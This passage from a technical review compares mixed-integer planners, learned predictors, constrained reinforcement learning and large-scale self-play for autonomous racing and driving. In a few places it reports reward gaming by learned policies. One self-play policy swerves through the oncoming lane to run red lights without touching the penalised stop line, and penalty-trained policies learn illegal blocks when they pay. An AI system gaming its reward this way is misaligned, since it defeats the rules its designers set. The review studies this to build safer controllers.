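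The failure rate depended on how the network was trained. When Le and colleagues trained it only to reproduce Gurobi's binary variables, 71.7% of the test plans violated a constraint. A network can get most of the 240 values right and still produce an impossible plan. They then trained it without Gurobi's answers, by passing each prediction through the quadratic program and penalising the cost and violations of the resulting path. Only 0.6% of the plans then violated a constraint, but the paths were further from the optimum. A mixture of the two methods came closer to the optimum, but 8% of its plans violated a constraint. At that rate, a controller planning 50 times a second would produce four faulty plans every second if the failures were spread evenly.

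*Equivariant Deep Learning of Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Solutions for Vehicle Decision Making* (Reiter, Quirynen and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that repairs faulty plans. Its planner drives on a three-lane road among up to five nearby vehicles and has to deliver a plan every 0.2 s. Gurobi missed that deadline in more than half of the planning steps and once took 4 s. The results in the table above also came from Gurobi with a similar encoding, but here the plan covers 10 s in steps of 0.2 s, which makes about 1,100 binary variables by the settings the paper lists. The laptop processor was also slower than the one used for the table.

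The replacement works in four stages:

1. Up to ten networks, trained separately on 100,000 exact solutions, each predict a full set of binary variables.
2. For each set, a solver computes a path from a quadratic program with slack variables, so the path may cut into another vehicle's safety area.
3. The planner keeps the path with the lowest cost, including the cost of the slack.
4. A feasibility projector looks for the nearest path that stays outside an ellipse around every other vehicle. It needs no binary variables, because the path it starts from already passes each vehicle on one side or the other, and it takes about 10 ms.

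The networks are permutation-equivariant, so listing the vehicles in a different order reorders the predictions in the same way and leaves the plan unchanged. An ordinary network would have to learn from examples that the order does not matter. The design also accepts varying numbers of vehicles, including numbers absent from the training data.

In simulated traffic, every version met the 0.2 s deadline. The slowest plan was computed about 100 times faster than Gurobi's slowest when ten networks ran in parallel, and about 25 times faster when the ten ran one after another. The loss in driving quality depended on the number of networks. In dense traffic, a single network had a driving cost 35% above the exact planner's, while ten networks came within 2%. In sparse traffic, ten networks were 6% above.

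The projector cut the share of infeasible plans from just under 10% to almost zero in tests on random scenes. A path with zero slack provably avoids the other vehicles' predicted positions at every step of the plan. But the projector searches only near its starting path, so it may miss a safe path that requires a different manoeuvre. In dense traffic, the versions with six and ten networks each had one collision, when a vehicle ahead began to change lanes and then turned back halfway. The exact planner had none. Reiter and colleagues expect emergency braking to prevent such a collision in a real car.

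The projector restores safe distances and keeps the path within the limits on speed, acceleration and road width, but it does not enforce racing rules that limit the number of lane changes. The planner of Reiter and colleagues penalises each lane change but sets no maximum, so their tests did not cover such a limit. A racing version would have to check the count separately, and if the networks had chosen too many lane changes, moving the path slightly would not fix it.

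A designer can guarantee more when a rule has a simple safe default. Mallick and colleagues train a network to pick the gears and leave torque and braking to an optimiser. If the network's gears allow no solution, the controller switches to a single gear that suits the current speed and holds it for the whole plan. They prove that this backup always works in their model, provided the engine and brakes can hold the car at a constant speed in that gear. The controller used the backup in 0.27% of steps, and in 2.15% when a strong headwind, absent from the model, slowed the car.

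The typical solve time fell to 0.03 s and the slowest to 0.19 s, with a cost only 0.3% above that of the exact approach. This is easily fast enough for one decision a second, but the slowest solve would be too long for a 25 Hz loop. The proof covers each plan on its own. With modelling errors, as in the headwind test, it does not ensure that the next planning problem will have a solution. A lane-change limit has a similar safe default, staying in lane, but that works only if the lane ahead is clear or the car can stop in time.

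A predictor certified before deployment needs no backup, at least within the model. Zamponi, Incerto and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Inductive Synthesis for Online Mixed-Integer Optimization*, build a decision tree that assigns values to the binary variables in each region of possible starting states. A verification program then searches each region for a state in which the assignment has no solution. If the program finds one, the algorithm splits the region and tries again, until no counterexample remains.

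On 1,000 test states for a small obstacle-avoidance problem, the certified tree never produced an infeasible plan, while an ordinary decision tree produced 22 and a random forest 24. However, 87 of the certified tree's plans were at least 5% worse than the optimum, compared with 12 for the decision tree and 11 for the random forest. The method's main limitation is problem size. The test problem had one obstacle, three time steps and two numbers to describe the state. The number of regions to certify is likely to grow quickly with each added vehicle, so a traffic scene with five vehicles seems too large for the method in its current form.

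### How much of the forecast holds

The forecast that mixed-integer solvers are too slow for 25 to 50 Hz combines several claims, and the measurements support them unevenly.

Whether a mixed-integer program can be solved in time depends largely on how many binary variables it has. A program with a handful, such as the choice of passing side, takes about 5 ms to solve on a laptop processor. With a few hundred and a linear car model, Gurobi on a desktop processor is just fast enough for 25 Hz but too slow for 50 Hz. With about a thousand, it cannot reliably run at 5 Hz.

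Even the linear road planner is too slow on in-car hardware, as forecast. The MicroAutoBox-III would need to be about twenty times faster to bring the planner's slowest solve under 40 ms. Newer processors will narrow that gap, and using a learned model to predict the binary variables may close it, if the designer accepts some faulty plans or can repair them.

For nonlinear models, exact solving is too slow, as forecast, and it misses the deadline by a very wide margin in the gear-choice example. Approximate methods are nearly fast enough for the control loop, as the 30 ms reported by Quirynen and Di Cairano suggests, but they don't guarantee the best manoeuvre.

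Opponents' reactions are the strongest reason to expect an exact solver to miss the deadline. The road planner and the passing-side program are fast partly because their predictions ignore these reactions. The full problem of Zhu and colleagues includes them, and it took longer than even a 0.2 s time step to solve. The kart race has reacting opponents as well as nonlinear motion and a discrete rule, and none of these timings is for that game. It would be surprising if an exact solver could handle it in 20 ms.

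These limits apply to an optimiser that has to issue every steering command. At one plan per second, the road planner meets its deadline even on the slower dSPACE unit, provided it plans from where the car will be when the solver finishes, which at 30 m/s can be 23 m further on. The solving times are therefore a good reason to make the discrete decisions less often than the steering commands, but a much weaker reason to hand those decisions to a learned policy. The case for a learned policy has to rest on how well it drives and how reliably it keeps to the rules.

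## Training one policy with penalties, and what that guarantees

A compact policy can easily meet the real-time deadline. In *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the network driving a simulated race car took 1.4 ms per decision on average and 2.4 ms at worst, although preparing its input took another 75 ms. Whether such a policy obeys the safety constraints is a harder question, and the answer depends on what the training objective guarantees.

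### A penalty is a price

Training maximises the expected total reward, which is the average over everything that might happen in a race, penalties included. Suppose a win earns 100 points and an illegal lane change loses 5. On the last straight, the leader has used up its lane changes and a rival pulls out to pass. If the leader holds its lane, it wins half the time, for an expected reward of 50 points. If it swerves across to block, it wins 65% of the time, for an expected reward of 65 − 5 = 60 points. Training that works correctly will therefore teach the leader to make the illegal block.

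A penalty of 20 would stop this block, but not a block that raises the chance of winning from 30% to 60%. Only a penalty above 100 outweighs every possible gain. Early in training, though, a policy breaks rules by accident. With a penalty of 200, a policy that wins one race in ten and makes an illegal lane change in one race in three averages 10 − 67 = −57 points for racing and 0 for staying on the grid, so it learns to stay on the grid.

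*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses this trade-off to check published reward functions. If a function gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 1,000 for a collision, driving scores higher than parking as soon as the car averages more than 1,000 km between collisions. Even under the most cautious function in the comparison, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers would score higher by driving than by parking. Simply raising the collision penalty brings back the problem of the car that never moves, so the paper suggests starting with a small penalty and increasing it to its true value as the policy improves.

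A policy with a good average score can also cause rare disasters. Suppose one manoeuvre always earns 10 points, and another earns 12 points 99 times in 100 and loses 100 the other time. The second has the higher average, 10.9, so ordinary training, which maximises the average, leads to the second. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, instead trained a policy for road junctions without traffic lights on the average of its worst outcomes. Over the worst 5% of cases, the second manoeuvre averages −10.4 points and the first averages 10. This training changes which risks the policy takes, but Li and colleagues write that the policy has no formal safety guarantee, and they add a separate filter that corrects its commands.

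### Limiting the average number of violations

A designer who does not know the right price can set a limit and let training find the price. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps a separate count of costs alongside the rewards, and Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state its goal as

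maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J_R its expected total reward, J_C its expected total cost and d the limit. For the lane-change rule, the cost would be 1 for each illegal change.

The limit applies to an average over races. With d = 0.1 illegal changes per race, a policy meets the constraint exactly whether it makes one illegal change in every tenth race or ten in every hundredth. The standard definition also discounts later costs, usually by about 1% per step. At 50 Hz, an illegal change ten seconds into the race then counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start, so a designer who wants a limit per race has to drop the discount.

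Most methods enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty per violation. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. If violations exceed the limit the price goes up, and if they are below it the price comes down. In the blocking example an illegal block gains 15 points, so it pays at any price under 15. With d = 0.1 and α = 10, training might run as follows:

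| Round | Penalty λ | Illegal changes per race | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +8 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.9 | +8 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | +4 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 to 9 | 19 down to 15 | 0 | −1 each round |
| 10 | 14 | 0.6 | +5 |

The multiplier overshoots because the policy takes time to stop blocking. It then falls until the reward for blocking outweighs the penalty again, and the violations return. Hazra and colleagues describe this kind of method as prone to violations and oscillation in practice. Their alternative gives the policy a small bonus for staying under the limit. The bonus levels off so that it doesn't reward excessive caution, and it turns smoothly into a penalty once J_C exceeds the limit. Setting the limit to zero isn't a useful cure for the oscillation, because J_C can't be negative and so the multiplier can never fall.

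When the limit is above zero, no penalty singles out the policy that blocks just often enough to use up the allowance. Below a penalty of 15 the best policy always blocks, and above 15 it never does. At exactly 15, blocking and holding the lane earn the same, so every blocking frequency is equally good. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves the same point with a smaller example, in which the best policy within the limit takes the unsafe option 10% of the time, but the correct penalty makes every frequency from 0 to 100% equally good. The paper concludes that penalties alone are a poor tool for problems that allow some risk.

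### Asking for safety in every state

A stricter formulation requires that the car never violate a rule, whichever state it starts from. The state must include whatever the rule depends on, such as the number of lane changes already made for the lane-change limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) handle this kind of memory with a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and issues rewards accordingly.

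Requiring safety in every state creates one constraint per state, and each constraint needs its own multiplier. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain that a single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state, so the policy becomes too cautious where there is no danger and remains unsafe where there is. Since a car has infinitely many possible states, they train a second neural network that takes a state and returns its multiplier.

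Earlier multiplier networks were unstable. All the outputs share the same weights, so raising the price next to a wall also raises it in safe places nearby. When the policy then stops going near the wall, the network gradually forgets that the wall was dangerous. Zhang and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they added a penalty that grows with the square of the expected violations and takes effect at once, without waiting for the multiplier to catch up. Second, they compute a target price for every sampled state and fit the network to those targets:

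target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρ(F(x) − d)).

F(x) is the expected discounted number of violations from state x onwards, d is a tolerance, and ρ sets the strength of the squared penalty. With ρ = 3 and d = 0.1, a state whose multiplier is 2 gets a target of 3.2 if F(x) = 0.5 and 1.7 if F(x) = 0.

They tested the method on eight simulated tasks, such as steering a robot to a goal past obstacles, with five training runs per task. It gave the best balance of reward and violations among the methods compared, and its training was much steadier. Around an obstacle, the learned multipliers rise with the robot's speed, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

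According to the accompanying proof, the method finds the best policy that never violates the constraint, but the proof's assumptions don't fit driving. It assumes that the networks can represent any function exactly and that a blend of two safe policies is also safe. The second assumption fails when one policy passes the car ahead on the left and the other passes it on the right. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues also relaxed the limit from zero to 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too conservative. This allows a state with roughly a 10% chance of a violation in the next moment.

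### When a finite penalty is enough

However, Massiani and colleagues also prove in the same 2021 paper that, for a rule with zero tolerance, some finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe, meaning that it avoids failure whenever possible. No controller can save the kart once it is 15 m from a wall at top speed, so the theorem applies to the moment before, when the kart could still have braked.

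The argument runs like this. Once the kart passes the point of no return, it will hit the wall within some maximum time, and the penalty then falls due. The reward it can collect before the crash is limited, so a large enough penalty makes crossing the point of no return worse than any alternative that stays safe. Raising the penalty further changes nothing, because an optimal controller never pays it. The penalty is sufficient once it exceeds

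p* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T.

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, and T is the longest possible time to failure, in steps. R is the largest reward per step after the point of no return. R_out is the largest reward for a step that crosses that point or is taken beyond it, and R_in is the smallest reward for a step that stays on the safe side. V_min is the lowest total reward that the best safe controller earns from any safe state.

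A kart at its top speed of 15 m/s that brakes slightly too late hits the wall just under 2.5 s later, so T is 125 steps at 50 Hz. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, p* is about 256 with γ = 0.99, while the most discounted reward the kart could ever collect is 100. With γ = 0.9, p* is about 5.8 million. The penalty has to be larger when γ is lower because a crash 2.5 s away is discounted more heavily.

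The penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on the reward function. Massiani and colleagues computed exact solutions for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite was rewarded only for reaching its target orbit and staying there, any penalty above zero was enough. When it received the same reward for being near the target at any speed, the penalty had to be at least 111, because the satellite could collect rewards while speeding past the target towards a crash. Rewarding speed in racing has the same flaw, because it also rewards a kart that is going too fast to stop. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, where a designer can identify it.

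The theorem assumes that the current state and the command fully determine the next state. A rival driver breaks that assumption. If the rival is unpredictable enough, they could cause a crash from any state on the track, and then no controller is safe in the theorem's sense. For such systems, Massiani and colleagues recommend going back to a limit on risk.

The other gap is that the proof covers an optimal controller, not a trained one. It requires that what happens beyond the point of no return does not affect the values the controller assigns to safe states. A neural network uses the same weights to estimate values for both kinds of state, so a huge penalty for crashing can distort its estimates for safe driving. Massiani and colleagues write that their analysis "breaks down" for such networks, and they leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety. Very large penalties can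 also make training numerically unstable, so in practice designers look for the smallest penalty that works.

Many popular training algorithms, including those of Zhang and colleagues and of Leng and colleagues, weaken the guarantee further by adding a bonus for randomness, or entropy, which keeps the policy trying different actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this bonus even the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. A larger penalty can make the probability of a fatal action arbitrarily small, but no finite penalty makes it zero.

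With one legal and one illegal action, the odds against the illegal action under the optimal policy are e^(Δ/τ) to 1. Here Δ is the legal action's value minus the illegal action's, and τ, the temperature, is the weight of the randomness bonus. For the illegal action to have a probability of 1 in 10,000, Δ must be 9.2 times τ, and for 1 in a million it must be 13.8 times τ. The penalty has to create this difference in value, which doubles if the temperature doubles.

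Engineers can remove the randomness after training by always taking the policy's most probable action. The 2025 paper proves that the resulting policy is safe if the penalty is above some finite value. The proof again assumes predictable dynamics and an exact optimum, and it also requires a finite number of states and actions. In simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained with more randomness (at higher temperatures) kept further from the forbidden states and coped better when the experimenters disturbed their commands. They were also slower, and some of the hopping robots learned to stand still.

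### Small error rates over a whole race

These results leave a trained policy with a small but unknown chance of breaking a rule at each step, and a controller takes many steps. A 60-second run at 50 Hz has 3,000. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 at each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.9999^3000 ≈ 26%.

| Chance of a violation per step | Chance of at least one in 60 s |
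|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

To keep the risk of a violation under 1% per run, the policy can fail no more than about once in 300,000 steps. Real errors cluster in difficult moments, such as when a rival brakes early, so violations would probably come in groups and affect fewer runs than if errors were independent. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 steps, the average would be 0.3 violations per run in both cases.

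The number of decisions matters as much as the error rate. A planner that chooses a lane once a second makes 60 choices in the same run, so at 1 error in 10,000 choices, the risk of at least one error is 0.6%. This advantage holds only if the steering layer underneath does not drift over a line by itself.

### What penalties have achieved in racing

Leng and colleagues trained a policy, TraD-RL, to drive a single car around a simulated Berlin circuit as fast as possible while limiting two signs of instability: the yaw rate, which is how fast the car rotates, and the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction it points and the direction it moves. They limited the average cost of each using Lagrange multipliers, as described above. The last two columns give the number of violations in a lap divided by the lap time.

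| Controller | Lap time | Yaw-rate violations | Sideslip violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraD-RL | 53.9 s | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| TraD-RL without the limits | 46.1 s | 19.2 | 10.0 |
| Standard Lagrangian method | 104.6 s | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| MPC | 64.2 s | 9.0 | 1.9 |

The limits halved sideslip violations but added almost eight seconds to each lap, and they cut yaw-rate violations by less than a tenth. The standard Lagrangian method broke the limits least often but took nearly twice as long to complete a lap. It was much less reliable at keeping within the limits on a circuit in Modena where it had not trained, and its yaw-rate figure there rose to 16.5. Yan and colleagues warn that limits on an average can allow such violations when conditions differ from those in training.

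Leng and colleagues explain that the figures are not zero because their costs are soft constraints, which cannot guarantee compliance at every time step, and because the method averages costs over 40 steps, which can obscure a violation that lasts only one. They describe TraD-RL as reducing unsafe states rather than excluding them. The experiment provides less evidence about rules between drivers, since the car was alone on the track. The simulation also used a simplified tyre model.

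The strongest evidence for penalties comes from an older system, Gran Turismo Sophy, the 2022 policy of Wurman and colleagues that learned etiquette in the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. Thakkar and colleagues credit it as the first study to address the subtler rules of safety and fairness, and say that its rewards taught it when it was responsible for avoiding a collision and when it could be more aggressive. No formula gives the right penalty for a borderline block, so the human experts who judged its driving were in effect setting that penalty.

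A policy trained with penalties may be good enough for racing, where human drivers also break rules sometimes and are penalised for it. Massiani and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that engineers often deploy penalty-trained controllers on real machines, and they cite a benchmark in which simple penalties beat an algorithm designed for constraints. A designer who can accept an occasional illegal lane change has good reason to try a well-tuned policy first, but expert review of that policy isn't enough if even one is unacceptable.

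Later work has mostly added mechanisms around the reward. Thakkar and colleagues trained an end-to-end policy in Sophy's style, and it broke the rules more often than the two-layer driver built on the same kind of learning. They trained all their policies for the same number of steps, on two oval tracks, so the comparison doesn't show how well penalties could work with careful tuning. TraD-RL replaced fixed penalties with limits. Li and colleagues put a filter after the policy.

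Yan and colleagues call methods that restrict the actions themselves hard-constrained. The simplest removes illegal actions before the policy chooses. Their highway policy can speed up, hold speed, slow down, move left or move right. If moving left would break a rule, the software can set the probability of that action to exactly zero, whatever the network has learned. Li and colleagues point out that this largely works only for discrete actions. A policy that outputs steering angles has no single "move left" action to remove, because it crosses a lane line through dozens of small steering commands, and only the last of them breaks the rule.

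## Discrete choices, long horizons and unfamiliar tracks in a single policy

A better penalty cannot help a policy whose network cannot represent the right manoeuvre. Most policies that output steering angles are continuous, so a small change in the observation produces only a small change in the command. Passing an obstacle requires a choice between steering left and steering right, and a continuous network can switch from one to the other only by going through the commands in between, some of which steer into the obstacle.

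### Left, right and the obstacle in between

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a straight road, and a car hits it if the car's centre is within 1 m of the middle when it draws level. The policy steers left if the car starts on the left and right if it starts on the right. A car that starts 0.5 m left of the middle passes the obstacle 1.5 m to the left, and a car that starts 0.5 m right of the middle passes 1.5 m to the right. If the policy and the car's motion are both continuous, the passing position changes without jumps as the starting position changes. Between those two starts it takes every value from 1.5 m left to 1.5 m right, so some starts must end in a collision. Correcting the steering on the way does not prevent this, because the passing position already includes the effect of any corrections.

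A network that reacts very sharply near the middle shrinks the range of starting positions that lead to a crash but cannot eliminate it. If moving the start by 1 cm moves the passing position by 4 m, that range is 5 mm wide. With starts spread evenly over 4 m of road, one approach in 800 ends in a crash.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this argument in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the command depends only on the current state, and that the policy and the equations of motion are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that any change in output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. They also require the car to reach a goal region from every start by a fixed deadline, which rules out stopping in front of the obstacle.

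Under these assumptions, a continuous policy can still be safe if it always passes on the same side, but it then takes a long detour from some starting points, and in a race an opponent could easily learn to block it. No safe continuous policy exists if the possible starting points surround the obstacle, as they do for a robot that may start anywhere around a pillar and must reach one particular place. Cars on a road approach from one direction, so a continuous policy for them usually either takes a worse line or has a small risk of collision.

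In simulation, the continuous policies that Zou and colleagues trained did steer almost straight ahead from the middle of the road. The starting positions that led to a collision lay within a strip less than a centimetre wide, and in ordinary tests from random starts one of the continuous policies appeared safe and earned about as much reward as the new method. They repeated the test with a mobile robot driving at 0.3 m/s towards a square box. Under the continuous policy, the robot avoided the box when starting from either side but hit it when starting from the centre.

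The same problem arises whenever the right action changes abruptly between similar states. When another vehicle approaches from the side, the car should either speed up and go first or brake and go second, but in some states a continuous policy does neither decisively. In racing, a policy that blends "hold this lane" with "take the next lane" may drive along the line between them, where each small drift can count as a lane change.

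A designer can avoid the problem by letting the output jump. A policy that scores a short list of actions and takes the best one, like the highway policy of Yan and colleagues, switches abruptly when two scores cross. Zou and colleagues keep continuous steering but have the network output two candidate angles, each with a weight, and use the one with the larger weight. Each candidate varies smoothly, but the steering can jump when the larger weight shifts from one candidate to the other. Ordinary training tends to settle on a single candidate, so their training objective includes a term that penalises dropping one. With this policy, the robot avoided the box from every starting position they tried.

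In *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts*, Tang and Hauser (2018) trained an ordinary network on optimal ways to swing a pendulum upright. The pendulum can reach the upright position by turning in either direction. Near the point where the best direction changes, the network predicted a final angle between the two upright positions, which is not upright. Their alternative was to sort the training examples by type of manoeuvre, train one network on each type, and train a classifier to choose among them. If the classifier picks the wrong type near the boundary, the result is still a complete manoeuvre and only slightly worse than the best.

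Training the classifier and the networks together reduced the average prediction error but made fewer pendulum swings succeed. Averaging two manoeuvres tends to reduce the error but works poorly for swinging a pendulum. Average error could be a misleading measure of a driving policy for the same reason.

### Payoffs that arrive too late

A policy can also fail to learn the right manoeuvre even though it can represent it, because the benefit comes too late to matter in training. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, and the sum of these weights, 1/(1 − γ), is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, a common default, it is 100 steps. At 50 Hz that is 2 s, or 30 m for a kart at 15 m/s.

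The tactical planner of Thakkar and colleagues plans about 120 m ahead, a distance a kart covers in 8 s at top speed. In one of their races, the two-layer driver lost a little ground by taking a wide line into a corner, but this put it on the inside for the next two turns, and it overtook. Suppose a move like this loses 1 point now and gains 10 points 8 s later, which is 400 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the later gain is multiplied by 0.99^400, or 0.018, and is worth only 0.18 points in training. The policy therefore learns not to make the move, and would need a later gain of more than 56 points to learn to make it.

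| Discount factor | Effective horizon at 50 Hz | Weight of a payoff 8 s away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps (2 s) | 0.018 |
| 0.9975 | 400 steps (8 s) | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps (20 s) | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps (200 s) | 0.96 |

These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because karts earn rewards at every checkpoint and part of the benefit of a good line comes early. A discount of 0.9975 would still represent the race much better, and an engineer can set it by changing one number.

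Raising the discount makes learning harder, though, partly because credit becomes difficult to assign. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling a rotating detonation engine, notes that the effective horizon in steps is the physical horizon divided by the time step. With a shorter time step, credit for the same outcome must therefore be divided among more actions. When a kart gains a place after 8 s, the learning algorithm has to determine which of 400 steering commands deserve the reward, even though each lasted only 20 ms and hardly affected the result.

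The second reason is that errors build up. Many algorithms learn the value of a state from their own estimate of the next state's value, so an error in the later estimate carries into the earlier one. If each step adds an error of ε, the total can reach ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε with a discount of 0.99 and 400ε with 0.9975. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found this build-up even in a simple chain of states with two possible actions, and larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. On a task unrelated to driving, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that larger discount factors covered a longer horizon but made learning less stable. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) calls lowering the discount infeasible when a task is long and its rewards are sparse.

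The usual remedy is to make fewer decisions, as planners with longer time steps do. At one decision per second, a payoff 8 s away keeps 92% of its value even with γ = 0.99. *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018) has the policy decide once and then take no new action for several steps. This speeds up value learning in proportion to the number of steps skipped, but the car may react late to an emergency.

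### Rules that depend on the past

A policy that observes only positions and speeds cannot distinguish a kart that has used up its lane changes from one that has not, so it responds the same way in both cases. However long it is trained, it must either give up legal moves or make illegal ones.

A network with memory could reconstruct the count of recent lane changes, but including it in the observation is simpler. According to the appendix of Thakkar and colleagues' 2022 paper, every learned driver observed each kart's lane, its count of recent lane changes and the last checkpoint it had passed. A missing count therefore cannot explain why their end-to-end policy broke the lane-change limit.

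### Tracks the policy has not trained on

Thakkar and colleagues offer a different explanation for the weakness of their end-to-end policy. They trained their learned drivers only on ovals, then raced them on an oval and on a more complex track with tight U-turns and corners of changing radius. They suggest that the end-to-end policy learned tactics that work only on ovals, and that following waypoints is a simpler skill that carries over more easily.

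That may explain some of the policy's poor racing, but not its lane-change violations, which were about six times as frequent on the oval, where it had trained, as on the new track. The oval probably offers more opportunities to break the rule, which applies only on straights.

The standard way to prepare a policy for unfamiliar tracks is to vary its training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained road-driving policies in a simple simulator and tested them in CARLA, a more detailed simulator in which cars respond to the controls differently. The policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers randomly varied, by up to 10%, how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration during training. The change of map was harder to overcome. The policies had trained only on a map of Tartu, in Estonia,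 and sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns on CARLA's roads even when there was room to finish. The researchers suspect that such turns were too unlike those in training.

### Self-play on a very large scale

The strongest case for a single policy comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which describes Gigaflow, a driving simulator and training system built at Apple. One modestly sized network drives every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulation and learns from all of their experience at once. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a computer with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million km, the whole run cost less than about $8,000. The run used a trillion steps, 125,000 times as many as each kart policy received.

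Gigaflow avoids several of the problems described above. Its policy chooses among 12 discrete actions, so its commands can jump from one value to another. In training it decides every 0.3 s with a discount factor of 0.999, so its effective horizon is five minutes and a reward 8 s away keeps 97% of its value. In long tests the trained policy ran at 15 Hz, so it could plan far ahead and still react quickly. With an obstruction 156 m ahead, it took another route. During training, the simulator stretched, sheared and mirrored eight maps and varied the size and responsiveness of the vehicles.

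The policy outperformed specialist systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them, and two of these use real roads and recorded traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 of its collisions in 44,097 Waymax benchmark scenarios and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

In a separate test, 50 copies of the policy drove among one another and averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. That is 17.5 years of driving, or about 8 billion decisions at 15 Hz. At that rate, the chance of an incident in a one-minute race would be negligible, so a single learned policy can avoid crashes very reliably. The Gigaflow results also weaken the evidence from the karts, because Gigaflow learned some skills, such as merging across several lanes into one, only after about 100 billion steps. A policy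 trained for 8 million steps may perform poorly because it has had too little practice.

But the test conditions were favourable. The researchers removed the random disturbances, gave every driver a cautious style, and filled the road with copies of the same policy, which probably made the other drivers easier to predict than people are. Human drivers in the United States cover about 829,000 km per crash reported to police, but they drive among strangers, in bad weather and with imperfect eyesight. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception.

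More important for hard constraints, the 3 million km figure excludes rule violations. Gigaflow penalises running a red light with a weight that varies from driver to driver, and lowering the weight makes the same network more likely to run the light. The simulator also caps red lights at 10 s, because discounting gives drivers an incentive to run longer ones. Suppose a driver expects 10 points of future reward and the penalty for running the light is 1 point. Waiting 10 s delays the reward by 33 steps and lowers its discounted value by about 0.3 points, which is less than the penalty, but waiting a minute lowers it by 1.8 points, so running the light gives a higher return. The policy also waited at much longer red lights in the benchmarks, but the reward alone does not ensure that it will.

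On CARLA, the policy still recorded a few red-light violations on two of three sets of routes, and a few stop-sign violations on one. The researchers attribute many of these, though not all, to imprecise checks in the benchmark.

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system in 2026 and found that a policy can avoid a penalty while still breaking the rule behind it. Their simulator penalised a car for touching a stop line while the light was red, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to swing round the end of the line, through the oncoming lane, and run the red light without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the rest came from a difference between their definition of a violation and CARLA's.

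The researchers also staged 63 encounters at junctions between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid collisions but not which car should go first. At crosswalks, it drove across in front of a walking pedestrian in 15% of cases.

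These policies had about a tenth of Gigaflow's parameters and trained on 57 to 630 years of driving, so larger policies and more training might fix some of the failures. Scale alone seems unlikely to teach right of way, because the reward did not depend on it. Sisask and colleagues propose adding explicit rewards for traffic rules or learning from human drivers, but they acknowledge that they have no general test for whether a car has yielded at a stop line. Racing rules are easier to check, because software can count lane changes.

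A policy trained only by self-play may also settle on habits that other drivers do not share. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call the resulting conventions effective but "alien". They add 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the training, and the resulting policies coordinate with human drivers whose recordings were not used in training. Adding human data can bring a policy closer to what people usually do, which sometimes includes breaking rules.

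Large-scale self-play is a good way to handle long horizons and unfamiliar roads, and discrete actions and extra observations deal with the other two difficulties. There is much less evidence that self-play policies follow formal rules, and none of these tests limited the number of lane changes. PlusAI (2026), a self-driving truck company that trains its driving policy by self-play, says that its planner proposes several trajectories and a separate layer checks them for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck follows one.

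## Deciding what each layer controls

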